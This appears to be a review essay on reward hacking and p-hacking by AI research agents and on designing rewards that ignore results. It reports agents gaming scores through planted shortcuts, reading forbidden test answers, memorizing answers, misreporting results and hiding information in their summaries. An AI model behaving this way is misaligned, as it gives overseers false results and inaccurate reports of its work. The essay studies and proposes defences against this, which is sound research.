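Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, measured how often agents do this, using three data-analysis tasks with planted shortcuts. Each shortcut raises the visible score and fails on data the agent never sees. They ran seven agents on 180 task variants each, and two language-model judges labelled 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The rate ran from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. (Kimi's low figure is partly a matter of effort: more than half its runs logged no experiments, and the rate among the rest was 46.8%.)

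The 57.1% includes solutions that reached the shortcut through ordinary optimization, so it shouldn't be read as the rate of deliberate cheating. In one task, the same sources (users or devices, say) appear in both the training data and the visible test, so the agent can look up what it already knows about each source. That is a sensible method if the same users will come back, and the basic prompt asked only for the lowest error. An innocent explanation is less plausible for the other half of the runs, where the prompt explicitly warned against such shortcuts and the rate was still 54.0%. For six of the seven agents, a further judge found that the agent was aware of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both earlier judges had called reward hacking.

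The third task most resembles a study with a null result, because its labels are coin flips and there is nothing to find. The judges found reward hacking in only 16.3% of runs, compared with 82.5% and 72.5% in the other two tasks. This is encouraging, but the agents frequently read the forbidden test answers, and the judges counted this only if it affected the final submission. A human researcher who looked at forbidden data, found nothing usable and reported a null result would also have broken the rules.

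### What the prompt changes

The warning in BaitBench lowered the average rate by 6.2 points, but its effect varied widely by model. GPT-5.4 improved by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro got 8.3 points worse.

Before the main study, Prasad and colleagues had seen signs that a stricter procedure might do more to prevent cheating. They tried an open-source set-up called autoresearch, in which detailed instructions prescribe a loop of experiments and the agent must log every one, including failures. They saw no cheating, even after they added pressure to succeed and set unattainable targets. They also tried a looser set-up and removed its rules against specific cheats. The agent cheated in two of three runs, but in none of three after they added one line telling it to log its experiments. They concluded that strict instructions to follow a scientific process, combined with software that limits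 the agent's freedom, make cheating less likely.

This evidence is very weak. If logging made no difference and two of the six runs would have cheated anyway, both would land in the group without logging one time in five. The main study doesn't support the idea either. Its prompt used the autoresearch procedure, including a baseline run and a log of every experiment, and most runs still involved reward hacking. In a further test, the researchers asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it. The reward hacking rate was 56.3% with this request and 55.6% without it.

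But the BaitBench prompt only described the procedure, and no software enforced it. It is still unknown whether enforcement would help. That question is more relevant here, because a registered report also relies on an editor who can refuse a changed plan.

A prompt can also introduce a bias. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had the coding agents Claude Code and Codex test a well-known hypothesis about immigration and social policy. They distinguish the choice of method from the verdict, where a decision rule turns the estimates into a claim. According to a second-hand account in the blog post *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a prompt that invited confirmation raised the share of verdicts supporting the hypothesis from 10% to 90%. The agents left out the decision rule but did not change the statistical analysis.

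The same post reports an experiment in which Codex judged whether published findings could be reproduced. A confirmatory prompt raised its accuracy on reproducible findings from 62.1% to 74.1% but cut its accuracy on irreproducible ones from 90% to 60%, as we would expect if the prompt simply made Codex more likely to answer yes. PCI Registered Reports requires a table that fixes in advance what each outcome will mean. If the blog's account is right, a table like this would address the failure better than a more detailed analysis plan.

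Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, write that AI research systems p-hack "frequently and without human direction". They cite Luo and colleagues and a Stanford technical report by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* Neither is a good source for the claim that agents p-hack without human direction. Asher and colleagues varied how hard they pushed the agents in their prompts, so human direction was part of the experiment. Luo and colleagues traced the selection to software whose designers had given it the test scores. The Anthropic agents and the BaitBench runs without a warning support the claim better, although a human had still told the agent to maximize a number.

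### Differences between models

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes three runs each of Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 on Quran recitation data. Each of the three Codex solutions contained between 19 and 41 fixed numbers that looked like memorized answers, though some may have been legitimate constants. The Claude solutions contained none. Both agents had the same prompt and budget, so the prompt's wording can't explain why only Codex appeared to game the score. Codex's average error was about eleven times lower, so a developer comparing them on score alone would choose the agent whose solutions look memorized.

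Six runs are too few to rank the companies' models, and BaitBench gives the opposite order, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 76.1% and GPT-5.4 at 50.0%, though the model versions and tasks were different. A model's tendency to game a score doesn't seem to carry over consistently from one task to another.

The difference more likely comes from the models themselves, and so from their training, than from the software each company wraps around its model. Prasad and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same third-party software, and the rates moved by less than five points, in opposite directions. Neither change was statistically significant. But none of these studies trained one model with a reward for results and another without, so they don't show which part of training is responsible.

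### Two projects without a number to improve

The best counter-evidence comes from projects that look more like ordinary research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, one question each. One agent studied how to control the personas of language models, and the other studied how to detect when data no longer resemble what a model was built for. Each had six days, $3,000 of model usage and rented processors to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

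The researchers read the agents' logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, meaning hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents started with marketable claims but dropped them when the experiments failed. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case. The lack of significant reward hacking surprised the team, since seven of eleven collaborators had predicted p-hacking or cherry-picking before the runs. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding.

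The agents also had something of a motive to exaggerate, because they knew the final paper would face a conference-style review and their own AI reviewer kept rejecting their drafts. But they responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

The human reviewers were less impressed by the agents' conduct. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, wrote that its results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", which preregistration is meant to prevent. In the other project, the agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

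Some of the collaborators thought that settling on a negative result so early resembled reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues disagree, because their definition requires a paper that wins a high score for a marketable but unsupported result. They concede that the agents had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards a negative result. A weak null result let the agent finish a paper without fairly testing any of its ideas, which is arguably another kind of gaming, though not p-hacking.

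Two projects are limited evidence, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the findings tentative in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They also disclose that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI, and that some of the team think runaway self-improvement is unlikely. This might incline them to find the agents incompetent, but it gives them no obvious reason to find them honest. A more serious problem is that someone reading the logs of an open-ended project, unlike BaitBench's designers, doesn't know in advance where the shortcuts are and could miss subtle selection.

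Rewarding positive and null results equally would remove the reason to inflate a score, but it would not stop an agent from giving up after 14 hours and reporting a null result. It could even make this more common, because an underpowered null result takes less work than a fair test and would earn the same reward unless someone checked the study's power.

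## Designing a reward that ignores the result

To treat positive and null results alike, a developer has to separate the result from everything else about a study. Call the question q, the plan d, the conduct of the study e and the outcome y. A reward R is results-independent if

R(q, d, e, y) = R(q, d, e, y′)

for any two outcomes, y and y′, that the same question, plan and conduct could have produced. An agent that tests whether naps improve memory must earn the same whether or not they do.

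The definition covers only changes in y. If a null result prompts the agent to try nineteen more analyses, its conduct has changed too, and the grader can mark the agent down. Quality checks fixed in the plan count as conduct, even though they use the data. The grader may also consider how the study is likely to turn out, because a forecast made before the study depends only on q and d, so a results-independent reward can still favour safe hypotheses over risky ones.

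A reward that ignores the result can still be useless. A flat payment to every agent ignores the result, and so do some of the checks that developers already use, such as whether the agent finished the task or whether its code passes software tests. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) points out that a study with a broken comparison can still finish on schedule, and that a correctly written metric passes its tests even if the agent computes it on the wrong part of the data.

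### What searching for a positive result is worth

Suppose 30% of an agent's ideas work and always test positive. The other 70% do nothing and test positive 5% of the time. If each positive result earns 1 and each null result earns 0, an agent that runs one planned analysis per study earns on average

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 ≈ 0.34

If the agent tries up to 20 independent analyses on each idea that fails, a worthless idea has a 64% chance of producing a positive result, and the average becomes

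0.30 + 0.70 × 0.64 ≈ 0.75

The agent has more than doubled its reward without coming up with better ideas, and the share of its positive results that are true has fallen from 90% to 40%.

| Reward rule | One planned analysis | Up to 20 analyses | Gain from searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only positive results pay | 0.335 | 0.749 | 0.414 |
| 0.9 for any result, plus 0.1 if positive | 0.934 | 0.975 | 0.041 |
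| Result ignored | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Even a small bonus for positive results may do harm, though its effect looks slight in this table. Each extra analysis of a worthless idea has a 5% chance of producing a positive result, so it is worth running if the effort, measured in units of reward, is less than 5% of the bonus. With a bonus of 0.1, that threshold is 0.005. A human researcher might not bother for so little, but an agent can rerun a regression in seconds with almost no effort.

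Training can also magnify the bonus. Some reinforcement-learning methods compare several attempts at the same task and divide the differences in reward by the rewards' standard deviation. If the attempts earn the same marks for conduct and differ only in the bonus, this division gives a small bonus as much effect as a large one. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents to answer research questions from text and images, omits the division to avoid amplifying small fluctuations in the grader's scores.

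An agent can still gain by doing less work. Suppose the developer subtracts a penalty for compute from the reward, 0.20 for a full study and 0.05 for a careless one. If both studies earn a reward of 1, the careless agent ends up with 0.95 and the careful agent with 0.80. Audits that cancel the reward but keep the penalty would remove this advantage if they caught more than 15% of careless studies, although an auditor can't always tell low effort from bad luck.

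### What to show the grader, when to pay and when to refuse

The surest way to keep the result out of a score is to withhold it from the grader. Telling the grader to disregard it is much less reliable, even if the grader can check the facts. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge agent confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but still failed the run because an "expert" had left a false note reporting a problem. Its score was 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the note.

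The grader can score the question and plan before the experiment, when there is no result to withhold. Withholding the result is harder when grading conduct, because the grader needs the logs, which are full of results. A developer could mask the outcome, or have each record graded twice, once as it stands and once with the opposite outcome substituted. A consistent difference between the two marks would show that the result was affecting the score. Luo and colleagues used a similar method when they reversed the test scores.

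A score described as "process-level" can still depend on results. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) breaks an agent's work into framing, execution and response to feedback, but part of its assessment rewards reaching a high score early and keeping it. The assessment helps a developer see where an agent went wrong, but an agent that ran a perfect experiment on a worthless idea would still score badly.

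Rewarding the plan before the experiment runs makes the reward independent of the result, unless the grader tries the plan out first. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a related training method, which trains each step of a task only on the reward for that step. That reward can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will prove, but the overseer must not use what happened afterwards. In one experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then accepted or rejected them from the summaries. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, and the MONA method did not. But when the researchers scored each summary by letting a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision, the model encoded nationality again. By the same reasoning, a grader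 who runs a quick pilot to see whether an idea works makes the plan's score depend on results.

The developer then has to combine the marks. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a training method for agents that search for sources and write reports, uses a typical weighted sum: 70% for the quality of the report, 15% for citations, and 5% each for format, number of searches and length. In a sum, a strong part can make up for a weak one. If the question and plan were worth 70% and conduct 30%, an agent could get its plan approved, never carry out the study and still receive 70% of the reward. Multiplying the marks prevents this, but it encourages agents to propose easier studies. An ambitious plan marked 0.9 with conduct marked 0.6 earns 0.54, while a dull plan marked 0.6 that the agent carries out perfectly earns 0.60.

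Farquhar and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour in another experiment, where a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The grader marked the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. When trained with MONA on the same marks, it received less measured reward but wrote code that did better on separate tests. For a research agent, the equivalent would be to train the planning step on the plan's mark alone. The agent could then get a high mark for a plan it can't carry out, so the grader would have to judge feasibility as well. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA can't learn a brilliant strategy that its overseer fails to recognize in advance.

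Finally, the developer needs rules for cancelling the reward, for example when an agent fabricates data, deletes logs or changes the plan without saying so. These rules must apply equally to positive and null results. *Long-MDR* penalizes an agent for stopping after very few steps only if the run was unsuccessful, which makes sense because its questions have known answers. In open research, the same rule would penalize a null result from a careless study but not a positive result from an equally careless one. Auditors would create a similar bias if they mostly checked disappointing results, so they should pick studies at random.

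*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) penalizes agents for unused actions, whatever the outcome. A grader scores each action the agent takes from −1 to 1, and each unused action counts as −1. Suppose the agent may take ten actions and takes six, with an average score of 0.5. Its overall mark is (6 × 0.5 − 4) / 10 = −0.1. If it adds four mediocre actions that score 0, the mark rises to 0.3. The rule discourages agents from doing less work, but it also rewards them for adding mediocre actions.

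### Research City

Research City, a population of AI agents described in October 2026, pays for proposals before the experiments are run. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) report in *A Society of Researchers* that it has about ten thousand AI researchers, including a few hundred principal investigators who keep their identities and records from one project to the next. The three work at Transformer Lab, a Canadian start-up that also sells access to Primus, the research system the city runs on, so the results below are the company's own. The company also claims to have produced 30 papers of "Masters to PhD-level" quality in 30 days, according to BetaKit's *Transformer Lab wants to automate research with new AI tool Primus*.

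The city's only scarce resource is credit, measured in dollars of compute. A human "mayor" announces a call with a brief, a budget and a time horizon. Each principal investigator in the invited labs submits a proposal or writes a reasoned refusal, which the city also keeps. Three AI judges then score every proposal independently. The first assesses whether the method supports the claim, the second whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether the risk is worth taking. The highest-ranked proposals get grants, and unspent credit returns to the common pool. Each funded investigator directs around a hundred agents to carry out the project.

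A lab loses no credit for a null result. Some investigators, called skeptics, specialize in checking other labs' claims, and they can win funding for a replication whether or not it confirms the claim.

The grant depends on q and d but not on y. It doesn't depend on e either, because the city awards it before the work begins. Credit alone gives a lab no reason to follow its plan, so the city relies on skeptics and reputation to encourage that. In one funded project, an agent found another lab's experiment on the shared computers, treated it as its own earlier work and cited its numbers.

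So far the labs have filed about 150 proposals and the city has funded a few tens of them. No human intervened between the opening of each call and the first project reports. One small call drew nearly a hundred proposals, far more than human reviewers could handle carefully. On a 100-point scale, the boldness judge scored proposals about 12 points lower than the other two judges did, and Asaria and colleagues don't yet know whether bold proposals are scarce or the judge is too harsh.

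The mayor asked the labs to improve the pretraining of language models, without suggesting a method. Several labs chose to study growth, which means building a model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. One found a small gain but couldn't say whether the gain would remain if the small model's training counted towards the compute budget. A different lab then proposed to rebuild the experiment with that training included. It reported that the grown model had 17% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), equivalent to reaching the same quality with about 30% less compute. Other labs that tested the claim did not all agree, and nobody outside the company has reviewed the papers.

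The labs also reported failures. One found that widening a model late in training made it unusable, another that its two remedies for a demographic bias didn't work, and another that its own numerical prediction was wrong. We would hope to see this if labs lost nothing by reporting null results. But we can't tell yet whether the funding rule made a difference, because Asaria and colleagues have not run a comparison city that pays for positive results. The agent that Kirgis and colleagues ran on GPT-5.6 Sol had no such rule and still reported a negative finding.

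### Schemes that pay after the results

Asaria and colleagues contrast their city with MACC, a proposed competition in which agents post models, settings and scores to a shared board (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026). MACC would reward submitted results, including intermediate ones, and pay both agents when one successfully reproduces the other's result. This encourages agents to document their work, but it also gives the replicator a reason to find that the result holds up. Oyama and colleagues warn that agents could fabricate results in bulk or collude over reproductions.

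Beach.science is an open forum for research agents. In *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) describe a plan to give its agents more computing credit after their contributions pass checks for rigour, novelty and usefulness. They had not deployed it when they wrote. A grader could still judge rigour without seeing the results, even after the work is done. But results could affect the usefulness score, which the platform would base partly on citations. O'Mahony found that papers with more supported hypotheses attract more citations, and if agents cite in the same way, positive results will earn more credit. Beach.science's sister platform, ClawdLab, does better in one respect, because its labs can close an investigation as proven, disproven, pivoted or inconclusive.

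*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, May 2026), a position paper, proposes a public register rather than a new payment scheme. AI scientists would have to record each hypothesis in a machine-readable repository before any simulation or automated laboratory test. Bisht and colleagues argue that automated research could multiply p-hacking by orders of magnitude, and that registration takes an agent almost no effort because software can do it automatically. The register would also preserve failed hypotheses, which developers could use to train later systems to avoid repeating the same ideas. They concede that it would be hard to get everyone to agree on a central repository and comply with it.

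Like other preregistration without a promise to reward null results, the register would probably do little by itself to reduce the surplus of positive findings. It would help more with counting failures, but only if it recorded every run as well as every hypothesis. An agent can register twenty hypotheses as easily as one, so readers would need to see all of them next to any success.

### How results get back into the reward

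A reward can meet the definition and still favour positive results in practice, most obviously when the grader reads the finished paper and learns what the study found. A survey, *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), lists a preference for positive outcomes among the biases that AI reviewers may inherit from their training data. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests that reviewers trained on a mostly positive literature may also miss flawed work, but it proposes an experiment instead of reporting one.

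There is better evidence that AI reviewers respond to how a paper presents its findings. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated several rounds of research and review and found that AI reviewers overrated AI-written papers and undervalued critical work by humans, partly because of the wording. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites a trained simulator that learned to insert assurances of success, which raised its scores but not its accuracy. The paper recommends marking the work and the report separately, and checking each claim in the report against the records. It also suggests a test that pairs the same records with an overstated, a faithful and an overly cautious report. The mark for the work should be the same in all three cases.

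If funding depends on reputation, it can still depend on the results of earlier studies. In Research City, reputation comes from the success of past projects, and Asaria and colleagues have left open whether a well-executed null result should count as a success. If the judges see a lab's record, the design adds a lottery among proposals near the funding line to stop early winners from pulling ahead, but this reduces their advantage without removing it. Suppose a positive result raises a lab's chance of winning its next grant by ten percentage points and a null result doesn't. The lab then has the same incentive to search for a positive result as under a 10% bonus, even though no grant depends on the result of the study it pays for.

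Judges would find it hard to disregard such a record. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that AI reviewers gave higher ratings to authors with long publication records, sometimes enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight language models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note that called the text a revision and gave a previous score, chosen at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. Where the researchers added a warning to disregard the note, the shift did not shrink. They did not test high previous scores, so the experiment shows how a bad record could hurt an agent but not how much a good one would help.

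Early stopping is an easily overlooked way for results to affect the reward. An operator may shut down runs that look unpromising, and if unfinished studies earn no reward, null results go unrewarded. If compute is deducted from the agent's reward, the agent has the opposite incentive, to stop as soon as it sees a significant result to save compute. Checking after each of five equal batches of data and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%. The plan should therefore fix when the study ends, and the developer should deduct the planned compute budget, not the amount used.

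Operators can also reward results outside the reward scheme by choosing which runs and agents to keep. The chief executive of Autoscience, a company that builds research agents, recommends having 100 systems work on one goal and "taking the best of the results that come out", according to R&D World's *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*. This is ordinary engineering if the company then tests the chosen result on fresh data. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that the team behind The AI Scientist manually picked the most promising outputs at each stage before submitting papers to a conference workshop, which accepted one. The accepted paper shows what the system could produce with human selection, not what it typically produces.

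Selecting agents by their results between generations can completely undo a results-independent reward. Suppose a developer starts with equal numbers of agents that run a single planned analysis and agents that try twenty. The reward treats both kinds the same, but the developer then copies agents in proportion to their positive results. With the rates from the payoff example, 0.335 and 0.749, the agents that try twenty analyses make up 69% of the population after one round and 92% after three. To avoid this, the developer would have to select agents by their marks for questions, plans and conduct.

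## Scoring questions and plans before the experiment

A grader who scores a plan before the experiment can't be biased by the result, but also can't use it to check the plan. Journal reviewers have the same problem at Stage 1 of a Registered Report, and their checklists are a good starting point for an automated grader. However, PCI Registered Reports' *Guide for Reviewers* forbids reviewers from using AI to generate their reviews.

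### From reviewers' questions to criteria

Stage 1 reviewers judge the question, the hypotheses, the method and the planned quality checks. A language model grading plans can easily call any fluent one "sound", so a developer would do better to ask it narrower questions that it can answer by pointing to a passage or doing a calculation. Six criteria cover most of what reviewers look for.

To judge whether a question is important, the grader can ask the agent which decision or theory depends on the answer. An agent that can't name one hasn't justified the study. Ranking important questions is much more subjective, and a developer may prefer to leave that to people.

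Either answer should also be informative. An agent can fill in the design table that PCI Registered Reports requires, which includes an entry for the theory that the outcomes could show to be wrong. Chambers and Tzavella note that some of the most effective registered reports find a point where competing theories disagree and test it, so that a clear result either way counts against one of them. (Expected information gain, a measure based on forecasts, puts a number on this.)

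A program can recompute statistical power from the sample size, the noise and the assumed effect size. The assumed effect size is the weak point, because an agent can raise the calculated power to 90% by assuming a huge effect. When nobody can estimate the effect size, the Center for Open Science suggests planning for the smallest effect of theoretical interest. It adds that no result can refute a hypothesis if any effect, however small, would matter.

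The comparison conditions should differ only in the thing the study tests. In machine learning this usually means giving the baseline the same data, computing budget and tuning effort as the new method.

The decision rule has to specify which results would support the hypothesis, which would count against it and which would be inconclusive. If a later analysis depends on an earlier result, the agent can register the branches in advance. The plan also needs checks that the experiment worked at all, such as a positive control.

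*The Results-Blind Review Track*, the guidance on registered reports at the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, advises authors to simulate their data before the study, and a developer could require this of agents. The agent would submit its analysis code with the plan, and the grader would run the code many times on artificial data, with the expected effect present in half the runs and absent in the rest. This tests the power and the decision rule together. The score doesn't depend on the study's result, because the artificial data contain only what the grader put there.

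### One plan, scored and revised

Suppose an agent at a laboratory that trains small language models proposes this study:

> Removing duplicates from our training data takes a week for every new dataset, and we don't know whether it helps. We will train one model on the original data and one on deduplicated data, tuning the learning rate for the second, and compare their accuracy on a multiple-choice test. If the deduplicated model scores higher, deduplication works.

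Suppose also that accuracy varies between otherwise identical training runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. With one run per condition, the deduplicated model would score higher 50% of the time if deduplication did nothing, and only 76% of the time if it added a full point.

| Criterion | First plan | Mark | Revised plan | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Will decide whether to spend a week on each dataset | 1 | Same, and sets 1 point as the smallest gain worth a week | 1 |
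| Either answer informative | Interprets only a gain | 0 | Laboratory drops the step if the study rules out a 1-point gain | 1 |
| Power | One run per condition | 0 | 23 runs per condition | 1 |
| Comparison conditions | Tunes only the deduplicated model | 0 | Equal tuning and equal training steps | 1 |
| Decision rule | Any higher score counts | 0 | Fixed limits for each conclusion | 1 |
| Checks | None | 0 | Counts remaining duplicates and adds models trained on scrambled data | 1 |

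The 23 runs come from the usual formula for comparing two averages. For 90% power to detect a difference δ when runs vary with standard deviation σ:

runs per condition ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × (σ/δ)² = 2 × 10.5 × 1 = 21

A correction for the small sample raises this to 23. Under the revised decision rule, the agent reports that deduplication helps if the 95% confidence interval for the gain lies above zero, and that it hurts if the interval lies below zero. If the 90% interval lies between −1 and +1 points, the agent reports that any effect is too small to justify the week. A tiny but real gain can count as both helpful and too small to justify the week, and a result that meets none of these conditions is inconclusive. If deduplication does nothing, 23 runs per condition also give about a 91% chance of showing that the effect is smaller than 1 point in either direction.

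The models trained on scrambled data are the positive control. If they score as well as the others, the test can't detect even severe damage to the training data, so a null result would be very little evidence that deduplication has no effect.

The revised plan gets full marks, but its power depends on the assumed standard deviation. If it is actually 1.5 points, power falls to about 60%. The grader could ask for pilot runs on the original data alone, which would show how much runs vary without revealing whether deduplication works.

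If the agent had fixed everything except the tuning, the plan would still score five out of six, even though nobody could tell the effect of deduplication from the effect of a better learning rate. A plan should therefore get no reward unless its comparison is fair.

### Training on criteria taken from published papers

Training an agent to plan takes thousands of research questions, each with its own criteria, and experts are too slow and expensive to write them. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) extracted them from published papers. A language model, Llama-4-Maverick, read each paper and drafted up to three research goals, each with 15 criteria and a reference solution. A second model, Claude-4-Sonnet, cut each goal's criteria to ten and kept the best goal from each paper. The machine learning set had 6,872 training goals, drawn from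 papers accepted at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. The researchers built similar sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

They then trained Qwen-3-30B, a fairly small open model, to write a plan from the goal alone. A frozen copy of the same model graded each plan using the criteria and the reference solution. The copy can grade the model being trained because checking a plan against a list of criteria is easier than writing a plan without the list.

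For each criterion, the grader looked at the relevant part of the plan and listed which of seven general guidelines it broke, for example by being vague, overlooking a flaw or costing more than necessary. The criterion counted as satisfied only if the list was empty. The reward was

reward = (criteria satisfied / all criteria) − (1 if the plan breaks the format rules)

where the format rules limit the plan to 750 words. The model could reason at any length before writing it. In early experiments without the limit, plans had grown much longer, since a longer plan is likely to touch on more criteria.

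The reinforcement learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), divides each plan's difference from the average reward by the standard deviation. The model writes eight plans for the same goal. If they satisfy 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 8 of ten criteria, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. The best plan gets a weight of +2.1 and the worst −1.4, while the three average plans have no effect.

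In tests on a smaller model, training with both the general guidelines and the paper's criteria worked better than training with either alone. A stronger grader judged that the model trained with both satisfied 29.7% of criteria, compared with 20.9% for the model trained with only the general guidelines and 19.8% for the one trained with only the paper's criteria.

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare the plans the model wrote for 100 goals before and after training. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes allotted per judgement. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of judgements and scored its plans 7.89 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for the original model's. They also rated 84% of the extracted criteria as necessary for a good plan.

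The trained model's plans won on meeting the goal's requirements (77.1%), soundness (72.5%) and the results experts expected from them (73.4%). However, nobody ran the plans, and well-rated ideas can disappoint in practice. The trained model's plans lost on clarity (43.7%) and feasibility (36.4%). Feasibility matters for research agents because they have to carry out what they propose.

For medicine and the preprints, the evidence comes only from language-model graders. Goel and colleagues report a relative improvement of 12–22% in their abstract and 10–15% in their main comparison. A model trained only on medical goals also improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, so it probably learned general planning habits more than facts about a field.

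Results can't affect this reward directly, but the criteria come from accepted papers, and publication bias favours methods that worked. An agent that proposes a different, equally good method may lose marks. None of the seven guidelines explicitly covers statistical power or what a null result would mean, so a developer who wants plans like the revised one above would have to add those criteria.

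### Keeping the answers out of the question

Another weakness is that criteria can repeat requirements already stated in the goal. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, the goal is to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools, with a method that is "fully automated" and "scalable to a large number of tools". Two of the ten criteria check that the method is automated and scalable, so an agent can partly satisfy both by repeating the goal.

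Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this criterion leakage in *PaperGym*. To reduce it, they divide each paper into its research goal, background, method and experimental design, leaving out numerical results. One model writes the question from the goal and background, and a reference answer from the method and experimental design. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, drafts ten criteria from the question alone and ten from the question and answer. The pipeline then merges duplicates and keeps the ten most important criteria.

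The researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash which criteria a reader could infer directly from the question. It identified 3.7% of the criteria in PaperGym, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in five earlier datasets. Goel and colleagues' machine-learning and preprint sets had the highest rates, at 31.3% and 34.1%, or about three of the ten criteria for each question.

The same model wrote PaperGym's criteria and measured the leakage, so an independent check would be useful. Some leakage is legitimate. For example, if the goal sets a budget, the grader should check that the plan keeps to it. Goel and colleagues' grader already gives no marks for a claim without details of how to achieve it.

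It is also unclear how much the separation helps training. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on each kind of criterion separately and on a mixture of the two. Criteria written from the question alone gave slightly better results than criteria written with the answer in view (13.2 against 12.3 on their test of proposed methods), and the mixture did best, at 14.2.

Their training has two stages. In the first, a copy of the model is given the criteria and assigns a probability to each possible next word of a plan, and the model learns to match those probabilities without being given the criteria. The second stage is GRPO, with 70% of the reward based on the criteria specific to the question and 30% on Goel and colleagues' general guidelines. Average scores on five benchmarks rose by 5.6, 5.0 and 4.8 points for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, respectively. For the largest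 model, each stage alone added only 2.1 points.

PaperGym compares its training data with an earlier dataset, RubricHub Science. Language-model judges assessed plans for 685 goals and ranked the PaperGym-trained model first in 58.1% of cases, the RubricHub-trained model in 28.2% and the untrained model in 13.7%. This comparison used the smallest model and only the first stage of training, which has no reward. The result is evidence that the criteria are useful for teaching a model, but it doesn't show what happens when an agent is rewarded for meeting them.

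A separate comparison in the appendix shows the effect of adding the reward stage, and the results are less favorable. After the first stage, the small model beat the untrained one in 73.6% of comparisons. Adding the reward stage lowered this to 68.2%. The win rate rose from 63.2% to 80.0% for novelty but fell from 72.0% to 62.1% for scientific soundness. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to reward hacking, because the model wrote longer responses to match more criteria. They also note that most of their criteria concern the method and only 36% concern the experiment.

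### Scoring the choice of question

Goel and colleagues leave the research question to human researchers, and PaperGym supplies it to the model. *IdeaAnchor* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to find its own. The model receives the titles and abstracts of five to seven related papers and must identify a gap in them and propose a study to fill it. These papers are the ones that most influenced a later publication, and the criteria check whether the model's idea resembles that publication's. One criterion, for instance, requires the model to identify a mismatch between theory and practice that the later paper addressed.

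Chen and colleagues score research ideas without carrying them out. During reinforcement learning, GPT-5.4-mini grades each idea against a list of criteria, and the reward is the share it meets. On 924 papers from a 2026 conference, using expert-checked criteria, training raised the share of criteria met from 10.9% to 24.6% for one model and from 31.1% to 54.2% for a stronger one. In blind comparisons, human experts also tended to prefer the trained models' ideas.

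This reward comes closest to scoring the importance of a question, but it measures how similar the question is to one that somebody has already answered and published. An agent that finds a better gap in the literature gets a low score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the same papers could lead to several good ideas, and suggest using several later publications as targets. That would allow a wider range of questions, but the targets would still all come from published papers.

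### Does the grader agree with experts?

Researchers can test a grader by having experts judge the same plans and measuring the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In Goel and colleagues' study, a jury of three leading models agreed with the experts' consensus at a kappa of 0.297, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the jury and the experts each chose between two plans and split their choices evenly, they would agree on 50% of the goals by chance and on about 65% at this kappa. Such a jury is good enough to compare two models over hundreds of plans but not to judge a single proposal. The kappa is for the jury, not the weaker model that supplied the training rewards.

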